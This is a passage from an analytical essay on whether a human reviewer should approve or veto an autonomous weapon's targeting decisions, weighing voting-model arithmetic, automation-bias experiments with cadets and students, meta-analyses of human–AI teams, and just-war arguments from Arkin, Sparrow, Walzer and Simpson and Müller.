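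The assumption that both errors are equally harmful matters more for weapons, because most people would think it worse to kill a civilian than to miss a combatant. Nitzan and Paroush allow for this by adding two terms to the votes. One is the logarithm of the ratio of the two harms, and the other reflects how likely each answer was before anyone looked. The army then attacks only if the total is above zero.

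Suppose half the people are combatants, and the machine votes to attack while the reviewer votes against. Their weighted votes add up to 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21, so the army should attack if a wrongful killing and a missed combatant count equally. If a wrongful killing counts as much as five missed combatants, the army must subtract ln 5, or 1.61. The total is then −0.40, so it should hold its fire. With these costs, the best rule is to attack only when both vote to attack, which gives the reviewer a veto even though the machine is more accurate. The veto rule becomes the best rule once a wrongful killing counts for more than about 3.4 missed combatants.

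This also explains why the veto won at equal weights in the original example. Only one person in ten there is a combatant, which lowers the total by 2.20 before any votes are counted, more than enough for the reviewer's objection to stop an attack.

By the same arithmetic, it can be better not to attack at all. Nitzan and Paroush show that if the prior odds and the harms of the two kinds of error are lopsided enough, the decision-maker should ignore every judge. With the original figures, the machine alone hits 95 combatants and 18 civilians, so if a wrongful killing is as bad as six missed combatants, the army would do better not to use it. With an independent reviewer, attacks remain worthwhile until a wrongful killing is as bad as about 56 missed combatants. Commanders who want to use the weapon while giving civilians' lives a high weight therefore have a military reason to want a good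 reviewer.

### What the reviewer knows, and how sure the machine is

The voting result also assumes that each judge has a fixed accuracy, but a machine may be almost certain to be right about one image and little better than guessing on another. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the images and 59% of the time on the rest, for an average of 95%. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time on both sorts, the army should follow the machine on the clear images and the reviewer on the others. Together they would be right 97.6% of the time, even if the two kinds of error are equally serious and the two answers are equally likely. The example is weak in assuming that the reviewer stays at 85% on images the machine often gets wrong, since a blurred picture is difficult for both of them.

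Confidence ratings help in experiments. In the hardest version of the test by Steyvers and colleagues, a person and a program together identified 63.6% of the pictures when neither gave a confidence rating. Letting the person rate their confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" raised this to 68.6%, and adding the program's confidence scores raised it to 72.2%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked with several AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People with better-calibrated advisers were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the adviser's. A badly calibrated machine could have the opposite effect. One experimental US Air Force system reported 90% confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time.

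The reviewer may also know things the machine doesn't. An aid agency might have called her an hour ago to say it is moving patients through the village, or she might know that the men with rifles are police. Her accuracy on the video alone is therefore a poor measure of her value. In 2015 US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, although it had reported its location and was on the military's No Strike List. Devitt and colleagues note that the strike was a short-notice operation to defend troops on the ground, and that planning procedures like the No Strike List may not work well in such operations. Someone with the list open and the authority to stop the attack could have saved the people inside, even if they were bad at reading aerial images.

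Software can also check a list, and faster than a person can. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, by the management professor Michael Santoro, applies this point to a white van that may be carrying explosives. He argues that if soldiers can judge the van by its movements, timing and surroundings, engineers can in principle build those cues into a model. Otherwise, the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress. He concludes that an operator who has very little time and no more information than the system can't reliably override it. He says people should instead choose the balance between missed threats and civilian harm in advance, and watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

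Santoro is right about information that an army can collect in advance and keep up to date. A phone call from an aid worker is harder to build in, because nobody knows beforehand what it will be about. His conclusion is also slightly too strong, because a reviewer who sees exactly the same video as the machine can still help if she and the machine misjudge different people in it, as the independent veto shows. He has shown that identical information makes shared mistakes more likely, and that the case for a particular reviewer needs evidence.

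There is some evidence from outside the military that people catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls about child abuse were less likely to follow a risk tool's recommendation when the score it displayed was wrong. But according to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studies that report a benefit from human–machine teams often show only that people do better with advice from a more accurate machine than without it, which someone could achieve by always following the advice. An army deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer and the machine together make better decisions than the machine alone.

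### Delay and the combatants who get away

The figures so far assume that the reviewer decides instantly. Suppose instead that one in ten of the people she would approve as targets gets out of range while she studies the picture. The veto rule then hits 73 combatants instead of 81. Compared with the machine alone, it now misses 22 more combatants and kills 17 fewer civilians, so it is no longer worthwhile if the two errors count equally. To justify it, a wrongful killing would have to count at least 1.3 times as much as a missed combatant.

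Delay does little harm when the target is a parked vehicle or a building, and it may even help, since civilians can come into view while the reviewer watches. When the target is a missile seconds from impact, delay means the weapon fires too late to stop it. Putting the reviewer on the loop, so that the weapon fires unless she stops it, avoids the wait but limits what she can catch. If she has time to judge only one target in ten before the weapon fires, it attacks 94 combatants and 16 civilians, the same result as if she deferred to the machine nine times in ten.

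An army with time to spare could recover some of the missed combatants by sending the 31 people about whom the machine and reviewer disagree to another reviewer of the same skill. If her errors were independent of the machine's and the first reviewer's, she would approve attacks on 12 of the 14 combatants and one or two of the 17 civilians. In all, the army would attack 93 combatants and about three civilians. Sah and Stiglitz show that layers of review can reduce both kinds of error at once, and that the cost of adding more layers prevents perfect decisions. But the two human reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, as the correlation of around 0.7 between people in the picture experiment suggests.

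Finally, some of the combatants whom the veto spares may go on to kill civilians. The reviewer in the original example saves about 17 civilians and spares 14 combatants. If only civilian lives count, she does more good than harm as long as those combatants kill fewer than about 1.2 civilians each on average. Many will kill none, because the army may find them again the next day, or they may surrender or go home. The average could be much higher for gunmen on their way to a massacre, and in that case a commander who cares only about saving civilians might want the machine to fire without waiting for the reviewer.

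## What do human reviewers do with a machine's advice?

A veto protects civilians only if the reviewer sometimes uses it when the machine recommends attacking a civilian. Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few tests with people in military training. In May 2025 they had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identify aircraft. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants judged whether each plane was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the plane hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether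 the advice was right.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias. They count not switching when the advice was correct as algorithm aversion, which they put at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

These percentages are shares of all 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. After allowing for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The 8.3% estimate is a better starting point than the 3.9% share of all trials for judging how often a trained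 person accepts a machine's mistake.

The same correction gives a strangely high rate of algorithm aversion. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, the 229 recorded cases of aversion mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. The count probably includes many cadets who identified the plane correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 trials analysed almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a cadet who kept a wrong answer may have felt sure of it. The 44% is therefore poor evidence that future officers distrust AI.

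The gap in automation bias between cadets and the public is more convincing, though West Point's training may not be the cause. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The regression controls for practice scores, but this can't fully correct for a comparison group that may have been guessing or not paying attention. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar. Familiarity mattered in the full 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, though its effect did not rise or fall steadily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. These figures include changes from wrong to right as well as from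 right to wrong, so they measure the AI's influence, not how often it misled people.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be a good habit in an army that reports its test results honestly, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not have improved the cadets' answers.

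### Giving in when the evidence has gone

People gave in to the machine far more often in an earlier experiment. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students to play a drone operator. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and warned them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. In each of 12 rounds, the student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot could not see the photographs, and it disagreed with the student in half of the rounds, regardless of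 whether the student was right.

The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment, online with 423 American adults, participants reversed 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's humanlike face and gestures made little difference, since people reversed 65.1% of the time even when the machine's answers appeared in a text box. If the reviewer in the earlier example deferred to the machine in two-thirds of their disagreements, her veto would save about six civilians instead of 17, and spare about five combatants instead of 14.

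"Overtrust" may be a little harsh as a description of these people. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is barely sure of an answer and believes a partner is more capable has a good reason to switch. But they had no good reason for that belief, since nobody told them how they or the robot had done, and the robot had even warned them that it could be wrong. If the robot had been right 95% of the time, the same willingness to switch would have made them more accurate. The experiments do show that people will let a machine of unknown quality change their minds about whether to kill, at least in a simulation.

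In both experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy" when the robot disagreed. This is encouraging for a veto, which depends on the reviewer sticking with "civilian".

The 58% and 8% results are closer than they look, because Holbrook and colleagues count only rounds in which the robot contradicted the person, while the West Point estimate covers all wrong advice, apparently including advice that matched a wrong first answer. The tasks also differed in how well people could check the advice, which matters for weapons. In the easier rounds at West Point, cadets could see enough of the plane to check the advice against a guide, but Holbrook's students had only their memory of a symbol. The village operator is somewhere in between. She may be able to replay the video and see whether the man carries a rifle, but the video may not show whether he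 is a policeman.

### Why pairs often do worse than the machine alone

The advice in these experiments was no better than chance, but the dilemma about autonomous weapons concerns a machine that is more accurate than its reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than people alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

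One of the experiments shows both patterns, using the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the machine's. If that is right, an army that keeps a less accurate reviewer to catch the machine's failures may be relying on someone who can't recognize them.

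But in more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like the final-say rule, so the analysis provides less evidence about a veto.

Accuracy scores also tend to weight all errors equally. Suppose a veto saves five of the 18 civilians whom the machine would have attacked but also spares 14 combatants. Total errors go up by nine, so an experiment that measured accuracy would show a decline. An army that considers a wrongful killing as bad as five missed combatants would still want the veto.

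*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the problem was fading. The newest evidence, from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is less hopeful. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures. Pairs of people and AI again beat people alone (0.53) and again did worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (−0.35). Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 when their outliers are removed. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' final checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. Target-recognition software also differs from generative AI, so the 2024 analysis, which mostly covers older kinds of AI, may be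 a closer guide for weapons.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues from similar evidence that governments should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. It examines 41 policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion or demand "meaningful" human input. Green thinks there is little evidence for any of these three approaches, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release.

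Green thinks human review that doesn't work can be worse than none, since it makes officials comfortable with an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected and leaves frontline staff to take the blame when the algorithm fails. He thinks officials should improve such an algorithm or stop using it. An army could make the same mistake by fielding poorly tested targeting software because an operator approves every shot.

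Green's conclusion is stronger than his evidence on one point. The American judges did harm by overruling advice to be lenient, but a reviewer with only a veto can't order an attack that the machine advises against. The general pattern also has exceptions, such as the child-welfare staff who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. Still, Green identifies a problem that gets worse as machines improve. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which he considers harder than making the prediction themselves.

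### Hurry, workload and rare mistakes

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on a machine, though the evidence is mixed. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make people follow wrong AI advice more often. But it did lead them to give the AI's estimates more weight, and when those estimates were wrong, performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. Overall, time pressure still reduced performance less when people had the AI's advice than when they worked alone. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers more in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more features of the plane as well as allowing less time, so time pressure may not be the reason.

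Giving reviewers more time doesn't reliably make them less deferential to a machine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people with longer to think were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but they also tended to defer more to wrong advice. A conscientious reviewer may use the extra time to persuade herself that the machine is right.

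Armies also use this software so that fewer people can handle more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had reviewed them, each target would have had at most about 14 minutes of one person's time, though the actual number of reviewers may have been quite different. Fourteen minutes is enough to study a satellite image, but finding out that a building has become a school may take longer, particularly if that information is stored in another system.

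A reviewer gets less practice at finding mistakes when the machine is more accurate. In the earlier example, the machine was wrong about one in six of the people it flagged, so the reviewer saw errors often. If it were wrong about only one in 200 and she reviewed 50 targets a day, she would see an error about every four days. She would be right 99.5% of the time if she approved everything, and that might feel to her like good judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

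This suggests that the experiments with random advice underestimate how often reviewers give in to a machine's mistakes. Half of the AI's recommendations at West Point were wrong, and an alert cadet could notice this in the easier rounds. A reviewer who has watched a machine get hundreds of targets right would probably give in to its mistakes more than 8.3% of the time. If so, improving the machine reduces the value of her veto in two ways, since there are fewer mistakes to catch and she catches a smaller share of them.

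### Which remedies help

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer may reduce overreliance, but it can't be enough by itself. Green counts it among the promising options, and Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar prompts to think first reduced overreliance on AI. In Holbrook's own experiments, however, people committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, so their low rate of automation bias may not hold for an operator who sees the machine's answer before deciding, for example as a box around a man on the screen.

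Judging before seeing the machine's advice can also take longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment under time pressure in which people who saw the AI's advice before deciding were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. The delay may matter much more when the target is about to drive out of range than when it is a parked truck.

An army could go further and never show the reviewer the machine's advice. She would mark the combatants she saw, the software would mark its own, and the weapon could attack only people both had marked. She can't defer to advice she hasn't seen, although she might still make the same mistakes as the machine. But she would have more work to do. In the earlier example, she would have to judge all 1,000 people instead of the 113 the machine had flagged. Mixing the 113 with an equal number of unflagged people would hide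 the machine's choices and only double her original workload. The experiments by Kahn and Holbrook did not test this kind of blind review, and it might not work on a crowded or fast-moving battlefield.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well human-AI pairs performed. Green reports that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI explained its advice, but that comparison doesn't show that the pairs outperformed the AI alone.

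Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, even when people were explicitly told to verify the machine's output. The West Point results are consistent with this, but people weren't randomly assigned to the academy, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from its teaching. Green also mentions agencies that require staff to justify in writing any decision to overrule an algorithm and to get a supervisor's approval, a practice he wants researchers to evaluate. For a weapon, this requirement could backfire, because approving a recommended attack would take less work than refusing it. An army worried about automation bias might instead ask for a written reason to fire.

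Dividing the work between the person and the machine may be more promising than having both answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better relative to the stronger partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments also differed in other ways. Their 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments, which showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. A drone's software might find armed men, for example, while the operator judges only whether each is a policeman, wounded, or trying to surrender. She would no longer repeat the work the machine does better, but she could still struggle if the video doesn't contain the answer.

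### What students can't show about combat

No lives were at stake in these experiments. The cadets took part for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks, and they had to tell friendly planes from enemy ones, not civilians from fighters. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful. Neither experiment used working drone crews or targeting officers, who might know the software's weak points from experience, or might have stopped noticing them.

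It is hard to say how combat would change the results. Fear and exhaustion could make an operator more willing to accept any answer, but the crew of the Vincennes, under great stress, held to a belief that the ship's own data contradicted. Rank also matters, because a junior operator who doubts a target may be more worried about contradicting her commander than the software. If standing orders tell her to trust the machine, her agreement isn't evidence of a personal bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing such orders in experiments with whole teams.

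The West Point design also could not detect people who failed to act because nothing prompted them, only people who acted on bad advice. This gap matters for a reviewer on the loop, who supervises a weapon that fires unless she intervenes. She has to notice by herself that something is wrong, perhaps after hours in which everything went well. An army could test this in exercises by having the software wrongly mark some civilians for attack and counting how many the reviewer saves before the simulated weapon fires.

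## Can just-war theory accept more civilian deaths to keep a human decision?

Suppose an army runs such an exercise and finds that fewer civilians would die if the weapon fired without a reviewer. Just-war theory, the ethics of when people may go to war and how they may fight, clearly seems to favour removing the reviewer. *Ours to question why* (Fabre, 2025) describes broad agreement among British politicians and journalists that a just war needs a just cause, reliable evidence of that cause, and necessary and proportionate means. They also agree that minimising harm to civilians is paramount. A general who accepted all this and still kept the reviewer would have to explain why the reviewer's decision justified the additional civilian deaths.

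### What soldiers do wrong and robots might not

The best-known case for letting machines decide starts with how badly people behave in combat. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked non-combatants or damaged Iraqi property, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Very angry respondents were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

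Arkin expects robots to do better partly because they can risk holding their fire when unsure of a target, will have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and won't feel fear or anger. He also thinks a robot could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, as he thinks the crew of the Vincennes did. He adds that a robot could combine more information in less time, and could watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes, which might deter some crimes.

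Most of these are advantages over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. The village operator is already out of danger, so she can also wait. She can look at whatever the better sensors show, and a machine can report crimes without being allowed to fire. Speed and freedom from scenario fulfilment are better reasons to remove her, since the analysts who followed the white Toyota in Kabul misread what they saw even though they were safe at their desks. The survey doesn't help much here, because it covered cruelty and attitudes, not how often anyone mistook a civilian for a fighter.

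Arkin would still keep people involved. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) recommends robots for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and for wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He wants them to fight alongside soldiers, with an override that lets a person stop them, and he supported a moratorium until researchers could show whether they would save lives. But in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says that if robots came to follow the law better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided munitions.

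Sparrow rejects both of Arkin's main safeguards. The first is an "ethical governor", software that would stop the robot from breaking ethical rules. Sparrow replies that ethics isn't a list of clear rules in a clear order, and that a machine would have to understand ideas like intention and justice to apply ethics. The second is a human supervisor. Sparrow points out that a robot that needs supervision loses its speed and its ability to work without a radio link, two of the main military reasons for building it. Some designers would have the robot ask for help only when it is unsure, but he doubts that a machine with poor moral judgment could tell which cases are difficult. That is a good objection to relying on a reviewer who sees only the cases the machine sends her, but it doesn't apply when the reviewer checks every target.

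### From soldiers' safety to civilians' safety

Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk concerns soldiers. Under this principle, other things being equal, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer method could. The chosen method must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

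The principle extends easily to civilians: other things being equal, someone who orders an attack must not expose civilians to a risk of death that another way of carrying it out would avoid. If anything, this version should be stronger, because soldiers have often accepted some danger and civilians haven't. Under it, the army should remove the reviewer if the machine is safer alone. But the exception for justice also carries over, so someone who thinks it unjust for a machine to choose whom to kill can accept the extended principle and still keep the reviewer. The principle doesn't settle the dispute, but it does put the burden of argument on that person.

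The philosopher Erich Riesen, writing on the Blog of the APA, thinks the principle also requires a state to spare its troops unnecessary psychological and moral risk. Drone operators in Nevada are safe from gunfire, but some suffer from depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. His argument therefore requires less of the machine than Arkin's does, because an autonomous weapon would only have to follow the laws of war as well as the average weapon with a person in the loop. Riesen uses this argument to oppose a ban on developing such weapons, but he doesn't claim that armies should use them, all things considered.

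To show that moral risk matters, Riesen imagines two ways to decide on a strike against three terrorists that would also kill three civilians. One commander could decide, or a panel of eleven soldiers, ethicists and civilians could vote in secret. Riesen prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because guilt shared among eleven people does less damage than the same guilt borne by one. The example is odd for his purpose, because the panel puts more people into the decision. An army that accepted this reasoning could give three operators a shared veto. Spreading the blame might also make designers and commanders less careful. Riesen replies that this won't change how the machine behaves, but designers and commanders decide how thoroughly to test it and where to send it.

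Riesen also argues that a robot can take risks a soldier can't, because nobody dies when it is destroyed. It could use non-lethal weapons, or become the "dream machine" of the engineer John Canning, which would target weapons instead of people. A civilian who keeps a rifle for protection would lose the rifle but survive. This could protect civilians more than any plausible gain in accuracy, but Riesen accepts that a remotely piloted machine could do it too. Killing also becomes harder to justify, because an army whose robots can safely disarm people has less need to shoot them.

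MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, argues against the final human check. He says people would rather face a morally good robot than a bad human who would kill someone undeserving, so an attack should be under moral control, whether or not a human exercises it. Reconsidering can also make things worse, because a commander may have judged more clearly before launch than an operator will in the confusion of battle, and an enemy might hack the radio link that lets the operator recall the weapon. But MacIntosh accepts that reconsidering can be right when new facts show that the attack will kill many more people than expected. A phone call from an aid worker can provide such facts, so where the link is secure, his argument supports limiting the reasons for which a reviewer may stop an attack more than it supports removing the reviewer.

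### Double effect and who pays for safety

Just-war theorists have long used the doctrine of double effect to explain how an attack that kills civilians can be permissible. The attacker must aim at a legitimate target, must not intend the civilian deaths as a goal or as a means, and must expect enough good to outweigh them. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) found this too permissive because an army can foresee many civilian deaths without intending any. He added that attackers must try to reduce the deaths and accept risk to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France from a low altitude, which was more precise but more dangerous for them. Walzer thinks there is a limit to how much danger soldiers must accept, but he gives no formula for it.

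The doctrine doesn't fit misidentification perfectly. A civilian who dies because he lives next to an arms depot is killed as a side effect, but a drone that mistakes a man for a fighter aims at him. The people who chose the weapon and its rules, however, foresaw that it would sometimes pick the wrong person and did not want that to happen. Walzer's test applies naturally to their choice, and it requires them to show that they tried to reduce the number of such mistakes, even if that put them at some disadvantage.

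Walzer asks soldiers to bear costs for civilians' sake, and giving up the human decision might be one of those costs. If officers give a less accurate operator the final say because they would feel uneasy about letting a machine kill, they are protecting their own consciences at the expense of civilians. On Walzer's account, they should put up with the unease. Riesen and MacIntosh might not count giving up the decision as a cost, since they expect operators to be better off without the guilt. The answer is less clear if the army owes a human decision to the people it attacks, as those who object on grounds of dignity believe. Dropping it would then take something from the victims, and Walzer's rule gives no way to weigh that loss against their greater safety.

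If human review raised the death toll, the rule requiring it would be more like the ban on taking a dead person's organs against his stated wishes than like a safety procedure. Patients on the waiting list die because of that ban, and people accept it for reasons other than safety. Drug trials, which are a safety procedure, also lead to deaths. Regulators know that some patients will die before a good drug reaches them, and nobody accuses the regulators of intending those deaths. But trials are defensible because they prevent more deaths than they cause, and the review rule would not.

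But the surgeon who obeys the rule doesn't kill the patients, and just-war theory generally treats killing civilians as worse than failing to stop someone else from killing them. It therefore matters who causes the extra deaths under each review rule. If the village operator has the final say, the army itself attacks 45 of every 900 civilians instead of the 18 the machine would attack. A veto adds civilian deaths mainly when a spared fighter goes on to kill, or when a defensive shot comes too late. Just-war theory can accept those deaths more easily, unless the army is there to protect the people the fighter is about to attack. It is hard to see how just-war theory could accept the deaths from a final say without a strong claim about what the army owes its victims.

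### Which rule would a civilian choose?

A civilian in the village knows that the operator misidentifies 5 in 100 civilians and the machine 2 in 100, but he doesn't know whether he will be one of them. If the operator and the machine are his only options, he has an obvious reason to choose the machine.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this kind of reasoning to defend autonomous weapons. They start from a system's "tolerance level", the reliability it must have given its value, its cost, and who will suffer if it fails. Public authorities have a duty to determine this level for autonomous weapons, and engineers have to build to it. A bridge may be acceptable even though a flood expected once in 300 years would destroy it, and regulators might allow a malaria drug that makes no more than 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. A single hallucination wouldn't show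 whether the drug met that standard, and a single mistaken strike doesn't show whether a weapon is reliable enough. Judging either one requires data on many cases.

Simpson and Müller argue that enemy civilians can gain from the use of robots, because the alternative is a war fought by soldiers. They are answering the objection that these civilians, unlike the bridge's users, never agreed to the danger and gain nothing from it. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are still better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Simpson and Müller require that robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. Under the second condition, an army would have to keep a reviewer whose veto lowers the risk and remove one whose final say raises it.

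They also want to avoid saying that some people may die so that others can be safer. Here they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. Lenman compares policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G:

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
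| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Lenman rejects F because he thinks anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions aimed at each person's safety, and must be able to justify the risk by reasons that each of them has. Policy G passes this test because everyone's risk falls, even though some people gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G, because the soldiers they replace would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than before.

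This is a good answer to the view that one person's rights can't be overridden to save a larger number of people. The machine may still kill a man whom the operator would have spared, under a rule that saved other people. But before anyone knew whom the machine would kill, the rule lowered his risk too, so the army didn't sacrifice him for the others. Simpson and Müller add that killing a civilian can infringe his right to life without violating it, if the act that led to his death was permissible.

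The answer depends on the machine being safer for everyone, and a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 50 of the 900 civilians are herders who carry long sticks. The machine mistakes 10 of them for fighters but only 8 of the other 850 civilians, so its overall error rate is still 2%. The operator mistakes 5% of each group. Policy F, replacing her with this machine, cuts the number of civilians attacked from 45 to 18 but raises each herder's risk from 5% to 20%. A herder might agree to it if he didn't know his own occupation, but Lenman asks for reasons that each actual person has, and an actual herder knows he is a herder.

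A veto avoids this problem. The weapon attacks only people the operator has also marked, so nobody faces a higher risk of mistaken attack than under the machine alone. If her mistakes about herders are independent of the machine's, a herder's risk falls to 1%. Every civilian in the village would then choose the veto over the other two arrangements, unless spared fighters were a bigger danger to him than the weapon. Those fighters may be more dangerous to civilians on the attacker's side, who could reasonably choose differently. Lenman's test gives no simple answer when two groups of civilians need protection from different people.

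Sparrow distrusts this way of arguing. He discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow thinks consent like this is coerced, because an army is telling people it will risk their lives with either robots or soldiers. He concludes that their preference matters only as a sign that fewer people would die.

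Sparrow is right that it can't justify the war or the attack. But if the attack is otherwise justified and will happen anyway, the army still needs a reason to choose the method that puts each civilian in more danger. Simpson and Müller's argument also concerns each person's risk, which undermines Sparrow's claim that no one could defend an imperfect machine without counting only total deaths. His suggestion that the right standard may be perfection doesn't help in choosing between the machine and the operator, because both make mistakes.

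### Fewer mistakes per attack and more attacks

Removing the human reviewer may change both the number of attacks and the average number of wrongful deaths per attack. Multiplying the two gives the total number of wrongful deaths, so an army that halves its error rate but triples its attacks will kill 50% more civilians than before.

The number of civilians attacked can rise even if attacks increase only a little. Suppose operators have the final say, and an army has only enough of them to cover one place, with 100 combatants and 900 civilians. They attack 95 combatants and 45 civilians. The army then switches to the machine, which attacks 95 combatants and 18 civilians. Since the machine doesn't need operators, the army also uses it in two places where only 10 people in 1,000 are combatants, and there it attacks 19 combatants and about 40 civilians. The army now attacks 58 civilians instead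 of 45, although the share of civilians it attacks by mistake has fallen from 5% to 2% and it attacks less than a quarter more people overall.

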